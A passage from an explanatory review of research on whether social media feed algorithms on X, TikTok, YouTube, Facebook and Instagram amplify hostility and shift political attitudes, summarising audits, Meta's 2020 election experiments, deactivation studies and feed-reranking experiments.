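The rarest audit design is reading the platform's code. Reading it can show why a feed behaves as it does, which the other two designs can't, but only if the company publishes the relevant parts. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, a study of news apps, had inspected source code directly.

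### Anger and hostility on Twitter in 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter (now X) users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

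The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and among political tweets the gap was 0.75 SD. They were also 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Participants' judgements might reflect their own politics, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar.

After each political tweet, participants said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Ranked tweets left them feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). These were immediate reactions to single tweets, so they are not evidence of a lasting change in affective polarisation. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

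Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they had just read. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the political tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 SD lower. A feed can still hold people's attention with political posts they would rather not see. Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's own tests, the ranked feed got people to spend more time on the platform.

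The researchers simulated a feed ranked by what users say they want by choosing, from each person's 20 or so tweets, the ten they had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before, apparently because people object to hostility mainly when they are its target. The new feed also left people feeling no better about their opponents than Twitter's did.

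When the researchers broke ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, the feed contained considerably less hostility to the other side and did not fill up with tweets from the reader's own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more civil posts available might do better.

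### Stated values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X's feed matches what people care about in life. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a psychological survey of 19 basic values, which range from humility to hedonism, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds for the same 19 values.

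People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that clashed with them. The correlation between people's stated values and those in the amplified posts was negative overall and for supporters of both parties, but the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

Epstein and two co-authors explain the result in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. Most of what people do on X is liking posts, usually ones they agree with. They reply much less often, and many of their replies are to posts that clash with their values. If replies carry more weight than likes, someone who likes 20 posts about protecting nature and argues with one about deporting migrants may get more posts about deportation.

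Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Independent evidence indicates that X has weighted replies heavily. Bekavac and Mayer report that, in documentation published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author engaged with it. Those figures predate the study by more than a year, and the weights used in autumn 2024 are unknown.

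The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch, some of which could have other causes. People choose accounts that suit their values, so a feed that adds posts from strangers will tend to suit them less, even if it picks the strangers at random. The kinds of posts that X favoured may also contribute. The algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others or protecting nature. That tilt would make the feed fit the average Democrat worse than the average Republican, regardless of what either replied to.

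The article attributes the party difference to Democrats' replies, which go to posts they object to more strongly. Epstein was more cautious when speaking to 404 Media, saying that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), another study by members of the team, participants set up feeds ranked by values they had chosen. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in their ordinary feeds, which suggests that engagement-based ranking may be more unrelated to people's values than opposed to them.

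X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in August 2026 that the finding was out of date. Bier accepted much of the diagnosis, saying that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", and that angry replies did bring them more of it. But Bier said that X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost a month earlier, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The fix is plausible, since people presumably argue less with friends than with strangers, but this audit's data came from 2024, so only a new audit could establish how well it works.

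### Partisan accounts on TikTok

TikTok's algorithm chooses nearly everything a user watches in the "For You" feed, so posts from the accounts a user follows provide little basis for comparison. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead compared the feeds of artificial accounts with opposite politics. If the algorithm treated the parties alike, Republican accounts should get about as much Republican content as Democratic accounts got Democratic content.

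Every week from late April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Eighteen were trained for a day on up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party. The researchers had matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes. According to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, each account watched every training video for exactly one minute. The other three accounts, all in Georgia, skipped the training and stood in for politically uninterested users.

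For the next six days, each account scrolled through its "For You" feed and played ten seconds of every video. The team then wiped the phones and started again. Of 567 attempts, 323 produced usable data, covering more than 280,000 recommended videos. Three language models classified the politics of each video from its transcript, and the team used the majority label.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, and most of it attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans. Democratic accounts got anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts got anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time.

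As the campaign went on, the feed showed both Democratic and Republican accounts more content from their own side, but the increase was larger for Republican accounts.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. They calculated 48 versions of what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had picked videos in proportion to likes, comments, shares, followers and other public counts. No version produced as large a Republican skew as the real feed, and most produced a Democratic one. They also found that Republican videos with more comments from Democrats were not shown more to Democratic accounts, which counts against the idea that Democrats' interest in them caused the skew.

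These checks leave out viewing time, which may be the most important signal. Public counts don't include it, but Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicts how long a user will watch. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that, to explain the skew, a hidden measure of appeal would have to differ between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes do. But that multiple is hard to interpret without knowing how large the gap in likes was.

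The training material may also have contributed. Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators and Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok may have responded to differences in style as well as politics. The researchers had English transcripts for only 23% of the distinct videos, although a check suggested that these were typical of the rest. In their survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. This fits the audit, though people's impressions of their feeds are much weaker evidence than a recording.

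### AI agents on X

Scripted accounts behave crudely. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to control the accounts. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based typology of American political views, and ran 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all. GPT-4o used the persona and the text of each post to select whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts browsed X from election day, 5 November 2024, to 28 November, with four sessions a day on the "For You" feed and four on the chronological one.

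The table gives the share of posts of each kind in the chronological feed and how much higher or lower that share was in "For You".

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
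| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

\* Not distinguishable from zero.

A post counted as polarising if it set groups against each other in moral terms, for instance by blaming one of them or calling it a threat. The percentages are relative, so they can make a small change in something rare look large. The 39% increase raises toxic posts from 3.9% to about 5.4% of posts, or one to two extra per hundred. The percentage increase for polarising posts is smaller but amounts to four or five extra per hundred. The estimate for toxic posts is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 70%.

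The increase in toxic posts occurred only among left-leaning accounts. Epstein and colleagues found something similar for Democrats, but the agents never wrote a reply, so their own arguments can't have caused it. X may have treated opening the replies as a sign of interest, or it may have learned from real left-leaning users who do argue. Alternatively, the feed may have favoured certain posts for everyone. Morosini and colleagues give this explanation for right-leaning posts, which rose by nearly the same proportion for both groups.

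Each agent chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so any lean in those suggestions is already in the chronological feed, and the comparison can't detect it. The agents' accounts were also new, and the study covered the weeks after a presidential election, which are not typical.

The researchers also varied the age, gender or location visible to X while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. This made little difference on average. It seemed to matter for some personas, in different directions, but the researchers treat those results as exploratory because there were only 20 accounts for each combination.

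### Amplification of the right

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, according to a 2022 study described by Timothy Graham, a communication scholar. Bekavac and Mayer identify the study as Twitter's own research. The company could randomly assign real users to a ranked or a chronological feed, an advantage that outside audits lack. Bekavac and Mayer also cite an audit that used artificial accounts during the 2024 campaign and found a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new X accounts.

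The political lean of recommendations varies between platforms. In a 2023 paper that preceded their work on TikTok, Ibrahim and colleagues audited YouTube's political recommendations in the United States and found a skew to the left. So engagement-based ranking doesn't always favour conservatives. The direction probably depends on who posts on a platform, what its users react to and what its designers choose to reward.

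Published code might help separate these causes. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer reported on the code X released in 2025, which includes a label for each post's political inclination (left, right or neutral). X's language model, Grok, assigns the label when the feature is switched on. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for tracking and doesn't affect recommendations. Consistent with this, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or ranking model in the release that uses the label as an input. The software can, however, log how many posts of each kind it has served to a particular user.

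X's feed could favour right-leaning posts even without a rule that promotes them. The lean could come from the models that predict users' reactions, which X has not released, or from a rule with no political content. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of posts by users who paid for a blue checkmark, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. If paying users leaned right, this would have given right-leaning posts more reach. By 2025, those multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, but the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown weight.

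Bekavac and Mayer list 13 such dead ends, where working code depends on something X has withheld. They also found code that nothing uses any more, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist. Anyone who searched the release for suspicious rules without checking whether they still run could easily report a mechanism that X had abandoned. Even a careful reading soon goes out of date, and this audit doesn't cover the rewritten system X published in January 2026.

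### YouTube and the viewer's own choices

Around 2019, the usual worry about recommendations was the YouTube "rabbit hole", in which someone starts with an ordinary political video and the site's suggestions gradually lead them to extremists. Early audits gave this some support, as accounts that blindly followed YouTube's suggestions were eventually recommended ideologically slanted videos. But studies that tracked real people found that, on average, they didn't watch more radical content over time, and that those who watched it also tended to seek it out elsewhere on the web. Milli and colleagues cite further research in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

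Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argued that neither kind of study had the right comparison. Tracking what people watch doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Slanted recommendations also don't show that YouTube made anyone's viewing more slanted, because the same person might have chosen something more extreme without them.

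They solved this by using the real viewing records of 125 Americans, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. They set up four artificial accounts for each person, and all four watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar or picking a video at random from the homepage.

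The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real person had. The difference was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, who had kept choosing videos more partisan than YouTube's suggestions. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. The homepage took longer to adjust, especially for accounts with a long history.

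This is good evidence that recommendations were not leading the typical viewer down a rabbit hole at that time. It is weaker evidence that YouTube had no part in forming people's tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared viewers' existing tastes with the algorithm's next suggestions, but could not observe where those tastes came from. Recommendations might already have influenced each person for years before their first 60 videos in the study.

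These findings describe a past period. The viewing records run from October 2021 to December 2022, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the years after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. The records also come from desktop browsing, where people pick the next video from a list, whereas in YouTube Shorts, as on TikTok, the platform picks it for them. The Twitter audits from 2022 and 2023 describe a feed that X has since rebuilt. Even the X and TikTok audits published in 2026 use data from 2024, so they don't describe those feeds today either.

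The contrast between YouTube and the other platforms is smaller than it first appears, because the audits used different baselines. On Twitter and X, researchers compared the ranked feed with the latest posts from accounts people followed. On YouTube, they compared recommendations with the videos people then chose, which is a very partisan baseline for heavy viewers of far-right videos. The same feed could therefore be more hostile than a chronological one and still milder than what its most partisan users would choose themselves.

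### From exposure to attitudes

The same posts could shift people's attitudes in different directions. A Democrat whose TikTok feed is full of attacks on Democrats might come to dislike Republicans more, which would raise affective polarisation. She might instead begin to doubt her own party, which might lower it, or she might scroll past. An audit would record the same videos in all three cases.

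Artificial accounts add another difficulty because they don't choose as people do. The TikTok accounts watched every recommended video for ten seconds, whereas a person skips some and watches others twice, which keeps retraining the feed. The agents on X had instructions to interact with at least one post in every five, so that the algorithm would have enough to learn from. Such uniform behaviour is useful for testing whether a platform treats two kinds of account differently, but it is a poor guide to how much hostile content a real person sees, especially someone who has spent years training the feed to leave out what they don't want.

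## Experiments that turn a feed algorithm, or part of it, on or off

The most direct way to test whether a feed algorithm changes people's attitudes is to switch off all or part of it for randomly chosen users and leave it on for the rest. The largest experiments of this kind, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no effect on political opinions or partisan hostility. A 2023 experiment on X also switched an algorithm on for users who had not had it on before, which changed their opinions but not their feelings about the other party.

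### Three changes to the feed in 2020

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics work with its own researchers to design experiments for the 2020 US election. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance and made the final decisions about what they published. But Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its rapporteur, said that although the studies were rigorous, Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

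Three of the experiments altered people's feeds for three months, from late September to late December. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two of them. One gave the treatment group a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, and the other removed reshared posts from the treatment group's Facebook feed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported the third in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. That experiment moved down all posts from friends, groups and pages that seemed to share the user's politics, even posts about holidays and recipes. To estimate those politics, the researchers used Facebook's own software, which scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and gave each page the average score of its audience. They treated sources at 0.4 or below as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

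Meta recruited participants with an invitation at the top of their feeds. Iyer reports that 193,880 people consented, 1.3% of those who saw it. They spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user. Nyhan and colleagues had a final sample of 23,377 and weighted the survey answers so that the sample resembled Facebook's ordinary users.

The alterations changed the feeds a lot. The table gives figures from Iyer, Nyhan and colleagues, and the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

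| On Facebook | Ordinary feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Political content, relative change | – | +15% | almost −20% | slightly down |
| Untrustworthy sources, relative change | – | +69% | −31% | −28%* |

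\* Sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation.

The chronological feed also cut uvcivil posts on Facebook by 43%. Daily use among people given this feed fell by about a fifth, from 73% above the average user's to 37% above it. They spent some of the time this freed on TikTok and YouTube.

None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on how polarised people's opinions on issues were. The team had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce affective polarisation. Removing reshares had the clearest effect on what people thought or knew. It left them knowing less about the news, presumably because more than half of the political news in their feeds had come from reshares.

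### How small an effect the experiments could have missed

In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarisation was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03 SD. Nyhan and colleagues estimated effects on eight political attitudes, and seven of the estimates were 0.03 SD or smaller. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. They also looked for effects within particular groups, such as strong ideologues or people with little political knowledge, and none of the 272 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

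These results are precise for this field. Based on the standard deviation of answers in 1978, 0.03 SD on the thermometer gap would be about 0.8 points. If feeds alone caused the entire national rise of 0.6 points a year, they would add only 0.15 points in three months, far too little for even these experiments to detect.

The feeds might also have mattered so little for more ordinary reasons. In the like-minded experiment, the average comparison user saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average treated user saw 92 from such sources, or 51 fewer. Political content made up only about 14% of participants' Facebook feeds, so perhaps seven of those 51 posts were political. The posts that replaced them came more often from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side. People also made up for some of the loss by reacting to a higher proportion of the like-minded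 posts they did see.

The chronological feed is harder to interpret because it changed both what people saw and how much they saw. Dean Eckles pointed out in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that people use the platform less when the ranking is worse. If seeing more political posts hardened someone's views while spending less time on Facebook softened them, the survey might show no change. The participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, which may have influenced what the friends posted and shared.

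### The emergency measures

The comparison group's feed differed somewhat from the usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The chronological-feed paper had not reported these changes.

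The criticism concerns one of that paper's most quoted findings, that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. This is the same result as the 69% increase in the table, which uses the ranked feed as the baseline. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues tracked views of news from more than a thousand outlets. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% after election day and recovered the following March. So the ranked feed may have contained less untrustworthy content partly because Meta was reducing such content at the time.

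Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the ranked Facebook feed and 4.4% of the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 3.4% without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been 1.0 percentage point instead of 1.8. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the 24% fall lasted for only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that election misinformation may have surged in the same weeks, in which case their 24% understates the effect of the measures.

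Only Meta and a congressional committee have the full list of measures with their dates. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 12 in a leaked committee memo that Jackson helped write. One ranked posts lower the more likely Meta's software rated them to contain hate speech or incitement. Another lowered posts with keywords about voter fraud, and Meta dropped it on 30 November. Several others ended in December and came back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Iyer describes a later paper from the same project in which views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, which suggests that some measures started early. The comparison feed therefore probably changed at least twice while the experiment was running.

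The original team stood by its results. According to Jackson, they replied that they had always warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta claimed. Their paper had said that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, which compared a chronological feed with what Facebook was showing people that autumn, but a weaker defence of citing it as evidence about Facebook's feed in a normal year. If the measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the chronological feed had less to improve on.

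The dispute matters less for the other two experiments because participants in both groups kept a ranked feed. The emergency measures presumably applied to everyone, so the difference between the groups still came from the missing reshares or like-minded posts. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that some of the paper's other results might not replicate, but they did not measure polarisation and have no evidence that hostility would have changed. They worry more generally that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers were studying it, though they do not claim that Meta did this.

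### Paying people to leave

Some economists have paid people to stop using the platform. This removes the algorithm along with everything else, including friends' posts, groups and advertisements.

In the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three co-authors asked 2,844 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and then had a random subset do it (*The welfare effects of social media*). Deactivation lowered an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD. Of the index's seven parts, the largest effect was on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. This measured exposure to one-sided news, which would be expected to fall when people stopped reading Facebook. Without that question, the effect on the index roughly halves and is no longer statistically significant.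 Many later papers cite the result as evidence that Facebook polarises people, but the two measures of feeling towards the parties showed no significant change.

The 2020 version was much larger. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and their colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. According to Iyer, a random 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the others received $25 to stay off it for one week.

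Deactivating Facebook lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 SD (95% confidence interval −0.062 to almost exactly zero), and deactivating Instagram lowered it by 0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003). The Facebook result was barely significant before the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and not significant afterwards. Still, two separate samples gave nearly the same small reduction, which makes a real effect of about that size more plausible than either result does alone. However, strong Democrats who left Facebook became more polarised.

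People who left Facebook also did worse at recognising recent news events, by about 0.1 SD, but were perhaps slightly better at telling true claims from the misinformation then circulating.

If removing Facebook entirely for several weeks changes hostility by about 0.03 SD, its ranking algorithm alone probably changes it by no more than that over the same period. This inference could be wrong if the rest of Facebook makes people friendlier to the other side, for example by showing them posts from relatives who vote differently, and so hides some of the harm the ranking does. Political advertising seems to contribute little. In another experiment from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on polarisation.

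### Turning X's algorithm on

All of these experiments turned off a feed algorithm, or part of it, for people who had been using the platform, often for years. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could also test the effect of turning the algorithm on, because in 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the sample had chosen the chronological feed.

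The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they surveyed the participants and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one they had been using. Participants received a few dollars to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks and answer a second survey, and 4,965 did so.

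In the first experiment, about half of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one. In the second, about half of the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. Each experiment compares those who switched with similar people who kept their original feed.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, assigned algorithm | Began on algorithm, stayed | Began on algorithm, assigned chronological |
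|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of Republican issues among a person's priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The "Republican issues" were subjects that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The fourth row concerns Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

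Every difference between the first two columns is statistically significant, and none between the last two is. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction, and the reported P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The group that had the algorithm turned off was larger, and its estimate is precise enough to rule out a full reversal of the first effect, which would have been about −0.12 SD.

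The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers treat this only as a strong indication because the sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably.

Turning the algorithm on did not change partisan hostility in either direction. Its effect on a measure that combined party identity with affective polarisation was −0.004 SD. The P value implies an interval of only about 0.035 SD either side, much narrower than the one for opinions. This is partly because the first survey asked about party and feelings, so the researchers could adjust for each person's starting point, whereas they asked the policy and news questions only at the end. A shift in hostility as large as the shift in opinions would have been easy to detect.

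### Why turning it off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think that the explanation lies in the accounts people follow.

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds, one chronological and one ranked by the algorithm. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations' share was 26.7% in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones, while political activists' share was 21.5% and 27.3%.

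Some people then follow the activists they have been shown. The researchers obtained lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm followed more conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations) than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow more liberal activists, although the algorithm had increased the number of posts from liberal and conservative activists by about the same amount. The reason for this difference is unclear.

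Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithmic feed than for people who had never switched to it. If they had gone back to the chronological feed that day, they would still have seen much of what the algorithm had introduced.

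Participants who were moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in the kinds of account they followed. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already follow activists it recommended, and will keep seeing their posts after the switch. This would explain why participants' opinions did not change when the algorithm was turned off, since they still followed the sources that had shaped those opinions.

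The figures in the table fit this explanation fairly well. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave nearly the same answers as people who had used it all along. For example, 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed and 41.0% of those who had always used it. People who started on the chronological feed differ in age, education and race from those who started on the algorithmic one, so some of this similarity may be coincidence.

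### How well the explanation holds up

Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm's effects persist by combining results from two groups, one that gained the algorithm and one that lost it. The experiment never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They observed people starting to follow accounts only in the first group and continuing to follow them only in the second, and they did not observe how people in the second group had come to follow their accounts.

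This matters because the groups were not alike. People on the chronological feed had gone into the settings and rejected the default. They were slightly older than those who had kept it, more often white (82% against 77%) and more often college-educated (63% against 56%), and they used X more for serious news. The researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics and got similar results. They also used the characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed, and found that the effects differed significantly by people's actual choice but not by their predicted choice.

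Gauthier and colleagues could not adjust for whatever made otherwise similar people choose different feeds, which they suggest was a desire for control. Someone who wants to choose her own sources may also read political posts more attentively and respond to them more. In that case, the algorithm could change the opinions of the quarter of users who had avoided it without ever having affected the three-quarters who use it. This explanation fits the main results as well as the researchers' own, but it implies nearly the opposite for most of X's users. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning new users to a feed, or by giving users of the chronological feed the algorithm for some weeks and then removing it.

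The evidence on follows is also weaker than the evidence on opinions. Among 556 participants, the share following any conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, a difference of about ten people. This is smaller than the 7.4-point change in opinion on Zelensky, although it leaves out people who already followed a conservative account and added more. Reading the posts may have persuaded people directly, and their opinions could have lasted after the posts stopped appearing, even without new follows. That could explain why established users kept their views after losing the algorithm.

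Non-compliance is unlikely to have changed the results much. Most participants only reported whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. They may have exaggerated in order to be paid, but among those with the browser extension, whose feeds the researchers could check, 89% were on the right feed. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, so participants who ignored the instruction would usually make the effects look smaller. This could have hidden an effect of turning the algorithm off if people returned to their usual feed. But the results were similar when the researchers included only people they had observed on the assigned feed.

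The result also comes from only one platform in one summer. Elon Musk had owned X for less than a year and had not yet endorsed Donald Trump, and investigations of Trump were in the news. The feed leaned conservative, and opinions moved the same way. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push people apart, or might not change anyone's opinions. X has since rebuilt its ranking, so 0.12 SD is not an estimate of its current feed's effect.

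### Reading the Facebook results again

The X experiment is a good reason not to treat the 2020 results as settling whether Facebook's algorithm affects opinions. Those results show that removing ranking from established users' feeds for three months changed little, but not whether ranking had changed opinions when those users first encountered it. Nyhan and colleagues had noted a similar limitation in their own experiment, which reduced like-minded posts because increasing them seemed unethical. They warned that adding such posts might increase polarisation more than removing them reduced it. They also found no larger effects among people who had joined Facebook more recently, whose habits might be less settled, which is some evidence against the idea that long use had hidden the effect.

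The studies also measured somewhat different outcomes. The Facebook researchers mostly asked whether people's views had become more extreme or more consistent with their side, while Gauthier and colleagues asked whether views had moved to the right. If a feed moved everyone to the right by the same small amount, the distance between the parties would stay the same, and a measure of polarisation could miss the change.

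None of this supports the claim that ranking makes partisans dislike each other. Even if turning an algorithm off can't show what it did in the past, turning it on should show its effect, and turning on X's algorithm left hostility unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, but Piccardi and colleagues changed them within days on the same platform by moving hostile posts up or down. X's own algorithm may have changed the amount of hostility in these people's feeds too little to matter, since it also changes many other things, including how much entertainment they see.

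## Experiments that change what a feed promotes

Turning an algorithm on or off changes many things about a feed at once. Other experiments keep the ranked feed but change how much of one kind of content people see. Two of these, both from around the 2024 US election, found that such changes can make people slightly less hostile to the other party's supporters, although the statistical result is weaker in the larger experiment.

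### Reordering posts without the platform

Both teams worked without the platforms' cooperation by asking participants to install a browser extension. When a participant opened a feed, the extension intercepted the batch of posts from the platform before it appeared on screen. The researchers' server then scored the posts and returned them in a new order. The comparison group's posts also went through this server but came back unchanged, so both groups waited equally long for their feeds to load.

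Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 people, for ten days each, in the summer of 2024. They changed nothing for the first three days. After that, a small, fast classifier picked out the political posts in each batch, and the language model GPT-3.5 checked them for eight features that an earlier study had identified as threats to a healthy democracy:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
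- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days.

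One experiment reduced hostile posts by moving each one down the feed. The software calculated the number of places by multiplying the post's position by its number of features and then by 10. A post in fifth place with four features would fall 200 places, more than twice the 94 posts that the median participant saw in a day. The other experiment, with the remaining 529 participants, added about 11 hostile posts a day to the treatment group's feeds, taken from the feeds of other participants who supported the same party.

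### A week with less hostility, or more

A week with fewer hostile posts warmed people towards the other party by 2.1 points, and a week with more cooled them by 2.5. The differences were slightly larger in short surveys inside the feed, at 3.2 and 2.6 points. In these surveys, people who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Extra hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

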